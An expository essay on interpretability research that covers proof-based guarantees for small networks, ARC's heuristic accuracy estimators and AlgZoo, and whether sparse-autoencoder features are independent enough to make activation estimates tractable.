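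*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) studies networks that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two explanations already existed. In one, the network works with representation matrices and somehow uses its ReLUs to multiply them. In the other, each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to place 3, and treats the members of a class alike.

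Both observations held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, but neither says how the neurons work together. Their own explanation starts with a finite set of points that the representation's matrices merely shuffle. For the most common representation, ρ, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every pair of points p and q, and its score for the answer z is

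−Σ (over p and q) pᵀρ(z)q · ReLU(pᵀρ(x)r − rᵀρ(y)q),

where x and y are the inputs and r is a fixed vector. Since the matrices only shuffle the points, one can relabel the terms of the sum. After relabelling, the score depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. All 14,400 inputs are then the same problem in disguise, and running this idealised network once is enough to check them all.

This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The first has a set of five points and needs 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

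To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs. They wrote programs that take a network and an explanation and return an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Each program builds an idealised network from the explanation and computes the margin by which the right answer wins there. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than this bound. A misleading explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity for any explanation of a mechanism, however it was found.

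| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Points shuffled by a representation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was close to 100% for about half of them and zero for the rest. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of points or a vector r that varied between neurons. Among the 55 networks without these defects, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

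A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks, because the guarantee also depends on how the explanation is translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that their translation may have been needlessly pessimistic. Still, the proofs revealed something that the usual experiments did not. Supporters of the coset explanation had tested it by altering parts of the network and watching the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the explanation could not be right, the results still appeared to support it.

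### Finding the largest of four numbers

The method of scoring explanations by proofs comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The networks in the paper are transformers with one attention head and no ReLU neurons, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy over 151 networks is 99.92%. Checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs is slow but feasible.

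The network produces its output at the position of the last number, where its attention head weights each of the four numbers and copies the mixture to the output. A 64-by-64 matrix holds the scores that determine these weights, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Gross and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the best perpendicular axes for the rows and the columns. One component was about 620 times as large as the next, so the matrix is almost rank 1, meaning it is nearly the product of a single column and a single row. The rows are nearly identical, and the scores rise steadily with the size of the number attended to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

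They also used a low-rank form for the matrix that carries the last number directly to the output. This matrix has little effect on the answer. The matrix that does the copying has to favour the right output for each of the 64 numbers separately, and they could bound its behaviour only by multiplying it out.

Here are some of their 102 proof strategies, with the average guarantee and the approximate number of arithmetic operations:

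| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking all triples of numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a low-rank attention matrix | 67.5% | 4 million |
| The same, with both matrices in low-rank form | 61.0% | 2 million |

Most of the reduction in work came from separating the network's paths and from an argument about mixtures, not from new axes. The argument is that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. These two steps cut the work about four-million-fold and lowered the guarantee by less than five points. Rewriting the matrices in low-rank form did not noticeably reduce the work at this size, although it would help with a larger range of numbers.

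One of their tricks resembles tracking a covariance. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where both terms depend on y. If f = y and g = −y, and y can be 0 or 10, the sum is always 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it allows y to be 0 in one term and 10 in the other. Moving the part of g that depends on y into f before minimising removes this mistake. Without this trick, the third proof in the table guaranteed only 34.9%.

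The guarantees were better for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank 1, even among proofs of the same length, so the quality of the guarantee depends partly on how well the simple description fits. Small errors in the fit also add up quickly. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

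### Bounding errors and presuming them independent

A proof has to bound every error and every way the errors might combine. A heuristic estimate treats the errors as independent unless someone points out a connection. If a calculation has a hundred errors of size 0.01, a proof must allow for a total of 1, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. Independence isn't guaranteed, but when it holds, the heuristic estimate is closer to the truth than the proof's bound.

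Proving that parts of a network do not interact in some harmful way is often much harder than finding no sign that they do. The Alignment Research Center regards this as the reason proofs will not scale to large networks. Similarly, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) estimates the accuracy of a close variant of the network that finds the largest number. This variant reads ten different numbers, so it has about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. The estimator calculates the distribution of attention scores almost exactly, and stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the probability. It first assumes independence when it converts scores into attention weights, where it treats the ten numbers' scores as independent once the largest and the last number are fixed. It assumes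 independence again when it adds up the contributions to each output.

On a well-trained network, the estimated accuracy, measured as the probability the network gives to the right answer, was 99.992%, and the true accuracy was about 99.990%. Because that network is almost perfect, a harder test added random noise to all the weights. Over 100 noisy copies, the estimates followed the true accuracy but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The calculation took around three seconds. However, Wu suspected that the argument behind it contains too much information to count as a good explanation under surprise accounting.

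### Networks with fewer than 500 parameters

All of these tasks have a neat structure, and for addition and permutations mathematicians had worked out the right coordinates long before anyone trained a network. In January 2026, the center released a collection of tiny networks that are harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* concentrates on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time, and after each number x they update a hidden activation h by

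h ← ReLU(Wh + sx),

where W is a matrix and s is a vector. A final matrix turns the last h into a score for each position.

The smallest network has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has ten parameters. Its explanation uses regions instead of axes. The plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and the network is a different linear function in each because no neuron switches on or off within a wedge. ARC checked six wedges. In four of them the network is always right. In the other two, it compares the two inputs using weights that agree to about one part in 2,048, so the predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. The explanation is about 40 bits long by surprise accounting, and ARC considers this network fully understood.

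The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. Each neuron can be on or off at each of three steps, which allows up to 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to avoid checking them one by one. Its estimates roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

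Wu's thesis, which also covers covariance propagation, describes an exact method for lists of three numbers. The network has no biases, so scaling all the inputs by a positive number doesn't change its answer, and each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone cuts a polygon out of a sphere, and the polygon's area gives the probability of the region. On a sphere of radius 1, the area of a polygon with N sides is the sum of its angles minus (N − 2)π. Adding up the probabilities of the regions where the network is right gives its exact accuracy.

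Longer lists have no such simple formula, so Wu's estimator combines regions with covariances. It fits a Gaussian to the inputs that meet a region's first condition, refits it after each further condition, and drops the least likely regions. Wu also used the estimated accuracy as a training target. The resulting networks were often more accurate than networks trained in the standard way, but some sampling-based targets worked even better.

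The hard case has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. Its accuracy is 95.3%. It has up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to check, so ARC looked for features. Two of the neurons, numbers 2 and 4, form a small circuit of their own:

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

If the list starts with 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0). The two neurons always sum to the largest number so far (or zero if all have been negative), so the useful coordinate is a direction that combines them. Neuron 7 computes the largest number so far minus the latest one. Two more neurons compute the same difference but leave one earlier position out of the maximum. These quantities are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum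 falls to the second-largest.

ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it reached 99% accuracy. But that does not explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons. ARC interpreted five of those neurons with approximate formulas, and nobody has worked out how much the errors matter. The other 11 are mostly densely connected.

ARC challenged readers to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. An estimate for a single network might be right by luck, so a method's score is its average squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably. Sampling is hard to beat because one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications. With 3 million multiplications, one can run about 1,000 samples and typically get within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy.

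Keane has since sorted most of the neurons into comparators (such as neuron 7), "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons. If all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, the network is always right. Once those two have arrived, the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable, so the remaining steps combine into a single linear map. Three directions of this map account for 94 to 98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93% when the second-largest does. The natural regions therefore seem to depend on the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers, which gives 90 cases instead of 2¹⁶⁰. But Keane found these patterns by watching the network run. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights and also account for the eight smaller numbers, which presumably cause the errors.

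### Who found the coordinates?

In the successful cases, people knew the task and looked for coordinates that suited it. Some of that search could be automated. In the idealised addition network, independent component analysis would find the plane for each frequency, because a coordinate's fourth cumulant is most extreme when its direction lies within one plane. It couldn't choose axes inside a plane, where all directions look the same, but that would do no harm.

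Finding the planes would still leave the neuron layer unexplained. Researchers knew which frequencies the addition networks use before they knew how the ReLUs double an angle. They also knew which representations the permutation networks use, but could not get a useful guarantee until they understood how the neurons fit together.

Nobody can work out the right coordinates for a language model from its task. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC therefore seeks an algorithm that can use an explanation whether or not a person understands it. Such an algorithm may need information about how the network was trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' version of the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always match sampling assumes access to the training history of any trained parameters.

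## How can learned features turn high-order correlations into low-order ones?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from recorded activations, so it can be used on a network whose task nobody can write down. Whether its features would help an estimator depends on how they vary together. In the best case, each feature's strength is independent of all the others, and correlations of every order between neurons can be computed from each feature's direction and the distribution of its strength.

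### Cumulants of a sum of independent features

Suppose an activation x is a sum of m fixed directions with random strengths:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

If the strengths are independent, the average of exp(t·x) splits into a product with one factor per feature, and its logarithm into a sum:

log E[exp(t·x)] = Σ (over features j) log E[exp((t·dⱼ)fⱼ)].

Cumulants are the coefficients of this series, up to factorials. The degree-k part of feature j's term is κₖ(fⱼ)(t·dⱼ)ᵏ/k!, so matching coefficients gives

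κ(xₚ, …, xᵣ) = Σ (over features j) κₖ(fⱼ) dⱼₚ ⋯ dⱼᵣ,

where dⱼₚ is the entry of dⱼ for neuron p. This is the formula that made independent component analysis attractive, and nothing in the derivation requires m to be smaller than the number of neurons. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, use it for the case with more sources than dimensions.

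A neuron in the next layer reads the activation with weights w and adds a bias b, so its input is z = w·x + b. For k of 2 or more,

κₖ(z) = Σ (over features j) κₖ(fⱼ)(w·dⱼ)ᵏ.

The higher-order cumulants remain, but each κₖ(fⱼ) describes a single quantity, whose whole distribution takes little memory to store. For example, p determines the cumulants of every order for a switch that is on with probability p.

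Independence is a strong assumption about a real activation's features. With enough directions, one can write any single cumulant table as a weighted sum of this kind. By a theorem that Wang and Seigal cite, a typical fourth-order table for n neurons needs (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24 directions, rounded up, which is 715,553 at width 256. A dictionary with 2,048 features can match only very special tables, and independence requires the same 2,048 directions to match the table at every order.

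### Three features in two neurons

The three switches from earlier, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), give

x₁ = f₁ + 0.6f₃,  x₂ = f₂ + 0.8f₃.

Let each be on with probability 0.1, independently. Each then has variance 0.09, third cumulant 0.072 and fourth cumulant 0.0414. The two neurons depend on each other only because both contain f₃:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = 0.09 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.043

κ(x₁, x₁, x₂) = 0.072 × 0.6² × 0.8 ≈ 0.021

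κ(x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) = 0.0414 × 0.6² × 0.8² ≈ 0.010

In the neuron basis, we have to track each of these facts separately, and there are more at every higher order. The mutual information between x₁ and x₂ is 0.47 bits, exactly the information in f₃. A Gaussian pair with the same correlation (0.32) would share only 0.08 bits, so the covariance misses most of the dependence.

Now let a ReLU neuron look for the third feature by reading along its direction:

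z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.8 = 0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂ + f₃ − 0.8.

The bias keeps the neuron off when only f₁ or only f₂ is on. Going through all eight combinations of the switches gives the neuron's exact average output, 0.0394.

| What the estimator uses | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Exact distribution of each neuron, presumed independent | 0.0232 |
| Means and covariances of the neurons, treated as Gaussian | 0.0185 |
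| The same, plus the third cumulant of z | 0.0439 |
| Three independent features | 0.0394 |

The Gaussian estimate is less than half the true value, even though it uses the correct covariance. The third cumulant of z is 0.072 × (0.6³ + 0.8³ + 1³) ≈ 0.124, and including it removes most of the error. About 40% of this cumulant comes from cross-cumulants between x₁ and x₂, which an estimator working with neurons would have to track.

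Adding the fourth cumulant as well moves the estimate to 0.0482, further from the truth. A sum of three switches is far from Gaussian, so a Gaussian with a few correction terms approximates it poorly. If the features are independent, we can instead calculate the distribution of z directly by convolving the distributions of the features' contributions one at a time. On a fixed grid of values, the work grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas the number of on/off combinations doubles with each added feature.

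### How this gets past the linear limit

As their hexagonal outline showed, no linear coordinates make these activations independent. The three feature strengths can still be independent because the linear map goes from the strengths to the two neurons, rather than the reverse.

Recovering features from neurons is harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through the smallest case, in which two independent switches share one neuron as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half of each switch's variance, however rarely the switches are on. Estimating f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is correct unless both switches are on, and explains 89% of the variance when each is on with probability p = 0.1. Sometimes no decoder can recover the features. If three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, activating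 all three at equal strength gives zero, the same as activating none.

An estimator of averages needs each feature's direction and the distribution of its strength, but not necessarily which features were active on a given input or how strongly. This helps because the directions are often recoverable when the strengths are not. According to Wang and Seigal, if none of the independent sources is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel, the distribution of x determines every direction up to scale. In 256 dimensions, almost any set of up to 32,640 directions remains recoverable when one source is Gaussian. These theorems assume exact independence and a perfectly known distribution, so they guarantee little about a dictionary trained on a finite sample.

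### Superposition as a source of neuron correlations

A feature that lies along one neuron's axis adds nothing to any cross-cumulant, but one spread evenly over 256 neurons, with entries of ±1/16, adds something to all 32,640 covariances and all 2.8 million third-order cross-cumulants. We should therefore expect independent features stored in superposition to produce dense tables of neuron correlations. Two networks can also encode the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out. They would then need different lists of neuron correlations to describe the same features.

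But a rotation undid the mixing of the two switches, so mixing alone doesn't imply superposition. A rotation can't remove overlaps between directions, and Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on these overlaps. For m directions of length 1 in n dimensions, the squared overlaps (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least m(m − n)/n. With 2,048 features in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.058.

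Overlaps of that size add much more to a neuron's variance than to its fourth cumulant. Take a neuron that reads along d₁, and suppose that all the features have the same distribution and overlap as evenly as possible. The other 2,047 features together contribute seven times as much to the neuron's variance as feature 1 does. But they contribute only 2.4% as much as feature 1 to the fourth cumulant, because each overlap is raised to the fourth power. Together, the weakly read features act almost like Gaussian noise, so an estimator could represent them with a single variance and keep exact distributions for just the few features that the neuron reads strongly.

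### Building features into an estimator

Neurons that share features are correlated, so an estimator that presumes neurons are independent starts with a poor approximation and needs many corrections. If features are the separate causes of those correlations, presuming that features are independent should fail less often and require fewer corrections. Using features is worthwhile only if this saving exceeds the information in the feature dictionary. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the approach as a search for a basis in which the presumption of independence approximately holds.

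*Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders* (Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson) shows how such an estimator could learn its features without running the network. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder produce probability distributions instead of single values. The paper's autoencoder models each layer's activation as a sum of independent features plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Each feature's strength can have almost any distribution on a bounded range, stored as a histogram. The network's input must already be a sum of this kind.

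The network must change one direction at a time. A layer computes

x → Ax + wψ(u·Ax),

where A is a matrix, u and w are vectors, and ψ is a function such as ReLU. All the non-linearity depends on a single number, u·Ax. That number is a sum of independent contributions plus Gaussian noise, so convolution gives its distribution. The same goes for its joint distribution with a few other linear readings of the activation, and applying ψ then gives the distribution of those readings after the layer.

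The next step is to fit a fresh set of independent features to the new activations. The encoder estimates each feature from a small number of linear readings. The training loss then depends only on the joint distributions of a few readings at a time, so one can calculate the loss exactly, up to the coarseness of the histograms, and minimise it. The fitted features become the input for the next layer. The number of readings per feature has to stay very small because the histograms grow exponentially with it. With 100 bins per reading, the largest histogram has a million cells for one reading per feature and ten billion for two.

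The paper also shows how close this is to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. If we assume that the latents are independent and exponentially distributed and that the reconstruction error is Gaussian, we get the usual SAE loss, up to scaling and a constant. The loss therefore presumes independence, but training doesn't enforce it. The average of the penalty λ(f₁ + … + fₘ) depends only on the latents' means, so two latents with fixed means incur the same average penalty whether they always activate together or never do.

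Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson present their result as a proof that the calculation is possible, and they acknowledge its limits. Many distributions don't resemble a sum of independent features. Rebuilding an ordinary layer one neuron at a time takes one step per neuron, and they expect the errors from so many refits to be unacceptable. The loss bounds the error of a single step, but these bounds don't combine into a useful bound for a whole network.

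Even when a layer leaves its input unchanged, the best fit doesn't reproduce the exact distribution if that distribution consists of two independent on/off features whose directions are separated by a small angle. A likely reason is that the encoder must estimate each feature separately. When two directions nearly coincide, an activation might be evidence for either feature, and separate estimates can't represent that one is active but probably not both.

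### When the latents are not the features

The formula requires the activation to be a sum of features plus a small error. If the error is Gaussian and independent of the features, the formula still holds for cumulants above order 2. The 2012 paper *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* shows this for the fourth cumulants. An SAE's error depends on which features the encoder missed, so there is no reason to expect it to be Gaussian or independent of the features.

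In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq questions whether a network's features add up to the activation, even if each feature is a single number that can be read off linearly. Directions that do add up to the activation and have independent strengths would be useful to an estimator, even if they meant nothing to a person and the network made no separate use of them.

Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee independent latents either, even when the underlying features are independent. In the example with h = f₁ − f₂, an SAE with latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) reconstructs h exactly on every input. But its latents are never on together, although f₁ and f₂ sometimes are. With p = 0.1, the latents have a correlation of about −0.10, and an estimator that assumed they were independent would estimate the variance of h as 0.164 instead of 0.18.

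### After the next ReLU

Independent features also have to survive the next layer. The output of the neuron in the three-feature example is

h = 0.2f₃ + 0.6f₁f₂ + 0.6f₁f₃ + 0.8f₂f₃ − 0.6f₁f₂f₃.

One could treat each product as a new feature, but features that share a switch are correlated. The correlation between f₁f₂ and f₁f₃ is 0.09, and between f₁f₂ and f₁ it is 0.30. If each switch is on only 1% of the time, these fall to 0.01 and 0.10, so assuming that features are uncorrelated is more accurate when they are sparse, but still not exact.

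Networks may well compute such products as part of their function. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical construction in which one layer computes, for every pair of its input features, whether both are on. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. Every input feature then contributes to many outputs, so the construction makes the next layer's features correlated.

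### What one correlated pair adds back

Suppose that f₁ and f₂ in the three-feature example are on together 5% of the time instead of 1%, while each is still on 10% of the time. Their covariance is 0.04. For the neuron that reads all three features, this adds

2 × 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.038

to the variance, an increase of 21%. It also raises the third cumulant by 52%, through κ(f₁, f₁, f₂) and κ(f₁, f₂, f₂), which are both 0.032. The neuron's true average output is now 0.061. Presuming independence still gives 0.0394, which is 35% too low.

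If two dependent features are switches, we only need to add their covariance. Together with how often each switch is on, it determines their joint distribution and therefore all their mixed cumulants. In this sense, a high-order problem between neurons has become a low-order problem between features. Features with graded strengths can require more numbers, since a dependent pair can add k − 1 separate mixed cumulants at each order k. Three switches can also depend on each other in a way that pairwise covariances don't capture, as in the earlier example of the coin flips X, Y and XY.

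The number of possible pairs is a bigger worry. A dictionary of 2,048 features has 2,096,128 pairs, compared with 32,640 for the 256 neurons it describes. Using features shortens the list of correlations to track only if nearly all the correlations between features are small enough to ignore.

The covariances an estimator ignores may not cancel out, either. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to store which words occur in pieces of internet text. Words that tend to occur together ended up in directions that reinforce each other. A neuron that reads one such feature will usually read the features that occur with it with the same sign, so the errors from omitting their covariances add up in its estimated variance.

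Even tiny correlations can greatly change the probability of a rare event. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Now suppose a common cause, present in one input in a million, switches on all 20. The probability is then at least one in a million, but the correlation between any two of the features is only about 0.0001, which few people would think worth tracking.

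The training loss rewards a good description of typical activations, so it does little to ensure that other important features are learned. The Alignment Research Center notes that a "lethality" feature could be nearly useless for describing typical activations and still be crucial for predicting a catastrophe. It regards finding a loss that is sensitive to such features as a major open question. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is more pessimistic about the general problem of deciding how a model of activations should allocate its capacity. It says that a solution is crucial for explaining anything interesting and that nobody knows how to find one.

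## How independent are sparse-autoencoder features in practice?

An SAE's latents might not be independent in practice for two reasons. The network's own features may be correlated because the things they represent occur together in the data. The autoencoder may also learn directions that differ from the network's features, which gives the latents correlations that those features don't have. Most experiments address the second problem because researchers can study it with synthetic data, where they know the true features.

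### How training can create a correlation

Suppose a layer has a "dog" feature along (1, 0) and a "golden retriever" feature along (0, 1), each with strength 1 when it is on. Suppose also that 40% of inputs involve a golden retriever, 40% some other dog, and 20% no dog. The golden retriever feature is never on without the dog feature, and their correlation is 0.41.

An SAE with two latents could learn these two directions, or it could learn (1, 0) for other dogs and (0.71, 0.71) for retrievers. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but for a retriever the latents add up to 2 with the first dictionary and 1.41 with the second. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second, whose "dog" latent stays off whenever the dog is a retriever. This is an example of feature absorption, which *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes as SAEs becoming sparser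 by mixing hierarchical features.

The learned latents are never on together, so their correlation is −0.67. Treating them as independent gives an estimated variance of 0.48 for the activation along (1, 0), three times the true value of 0.16. The same assumption about the network's own features gives exactly 0.16, even though those features are also correlated.

### When too few latents may fire

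Correlations between features can cause problems in SAE training even when the features have no hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions. The features were orthogonal, so there was no superposition, and 11 were active on average. A random correlation matrix determined which features tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs on these activations with different values of L0, the average number of latents active at once.

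| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | The latents matched the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

With only five active latents, the loss was lower for a dictionary with the wrong directions, so the failure there was not just bad luck in training. An SAE with the correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, whereas the trained one reached 2.73. When two features often occur together and only one latent may respond, a direction between them gives a lower reconstruction error than either feature's own direction.

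In a smaller test with five features, latents picked up a positive component of a feature they were positively correlated with, and a negative component if the correlation was negative. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the correlation to zero, this mixing disappeared, even though L0 was still too low.

One response is to choose L0 more carefully. Mixed latents tend to point in similar directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average overlap between pairs of dictionary directions, which was smallest at the true L0 in their synthetic tests. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents each, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting known concepts at around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Using a JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own threshold for firing,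 can also help. It settled near the correct L0 in the synthetic test over a wide range of penalties.

Tuning has limits, though. On Gemma-2-2B the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of settings, so measuring it can rule out bad settings but not identify the best one. Some latents may also need a higher L0 than others. And if the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, mixing remains even at the best setting, a problem known as feature hedging. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the latents still contained pieces of the features that had no latent of their own.

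It's unclear how much these problems harm an estimator. Mixing makes a feature harder to interpret, but principal components are also mixtures, and the covariances between them are zero. These tests compare feature directions, but an estimator also depends on how the features' strengths vary together.

### Larger synthetic tests

SAEs can also fail to recover features that are independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 uncorrelated features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, three SAE designs recovered almost none of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance. A fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

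They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is a hard test because 32 features per dimension overlap severely, but TopK's first result shows that finding the directions was possible.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The features also have random correlations. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably have too few as well.

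The researchers treated each SAE latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the detector never misses a firing and never raises a false alarm. The best SAE design reached only about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

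Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the random correlations. Raising their strength from 0 to 0.25 increased the explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered the F1 scores. Changing the rank of the correlation table (the number of independent patterns it combines) from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

These results are less reassuring than they sound, because the correlations were weak. The benchmark draws one Gaussian variable per feature and turns the feature on when its variable exceeds a threshold. At the standard strength of 0.1, the typical correlation between two of these variables is about 0.05. If two features are each on 0.2% of the time, the correlation between their firings is then only about 0.001. Strengths much above 0.1 add little correlation, because the program shrinks the table whenever the shared patterns would account for more than 99% of any variable's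 variance, which keeps the typical correlation between the Gaussian variables below roughly 0.1.

The strong correlations in the benchmark come from the hierarchy. A feature that is on 0.2% of the time has a correlation of 0.45 with a parent that is on 1% of the time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise suspect that the hierarchy and superposition overshadowed the random correlations.

### Do newer designs help?

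Matryoshka, the design with the best F1 score, targets this kind of hierarchy. It trains nested dictionaries together. In the benchmark, the first 128 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. It also penalizes an early "dog" latent for not firing on retrievers when a later latent covers them, because the early latents then reconstruct those activations less well on their own. Matryoshka's reconstructions were worse than those of most other designs, which again shows that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to feature quality.

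Another proposal changes the encoder. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordinary encoder, which computes all its latents in one step, favours nearly perpendicular directions. Their alternative, Matching Pursuit, picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. On images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 directions and 10 steps, the directions in its learned dictionary overlapped more than those in the ordinary designs, but the directions it used for any single image overlapped less.

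Costa and colleagues call such features "correlated", meaning that their directions overlap, not that their strengths vary together. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstructions but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the superposition, Matching Pursuit explained even more of the variance, but its features got worse. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

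### How often latents fire together in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but we can count how often sparse-autoencoder latents fire together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with 41 active on average. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, recorded which pairs of latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and grouped the latents by how strongly their firings were associated.

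With two groups of latents, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than expected by chance.

Blocks are too coarse for an estimator that needs correlations at a single token. An average latent fires on about 0.25% of tokens. If it fired independently at each token, it would still appear in nearly half of all blocks, and two unrelated latents would share a block 22% of the time. Those two latents would fire together on about six tokens in a million. The groups therefore show that topics link the latents, but we can't use them to count the pairs that are strongly correlated at the same token.

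Topics alone can produce many weak correlations that together have a large effect. Suppose half of all tokens come from code, and 8,192 latents each fire on 0.5% of code tokens, independently of one another, and never fire elsewhere. Across all tokens, any two of these latents have a correlation of only 0.0025. But the number active on a token has a variance of about 440, more than 20 times the 20.4 expected if they were independent across all tokens.

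This is a problem for the idea of tracking a sparse set of feature pairs and ignoring the rest. That works if the important correlations are few and strong, like those between a feature and its parent. But the code example has 33.5 million pairs, and none stands out. It would be better there to track one extra variable, whether the token comes from code, because the latents are independent once that is known. SynthSAEBench stores its random correlations in a similarly compact form, using 25 numbers per feature, or 409,600 in all, instead of 134 million separate correlations. It is not known whether a real model's latents can be described this compactly.

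Some latents aren't sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and, as its title indicates, defends them as real features. Two unrelated dense latents would fire together on at least 1% of tokens. Dense latents also make the presumption of independence less accurate after the next ReLU, where it works best for rare features.

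### Are pairs enough?

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much two latents interact in the reconstructed activation. For latents zᵢ and zⱼ with directions dᵢ and dⱼ, they define

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × P(both active) × E[zᵢzⱼ | both active].

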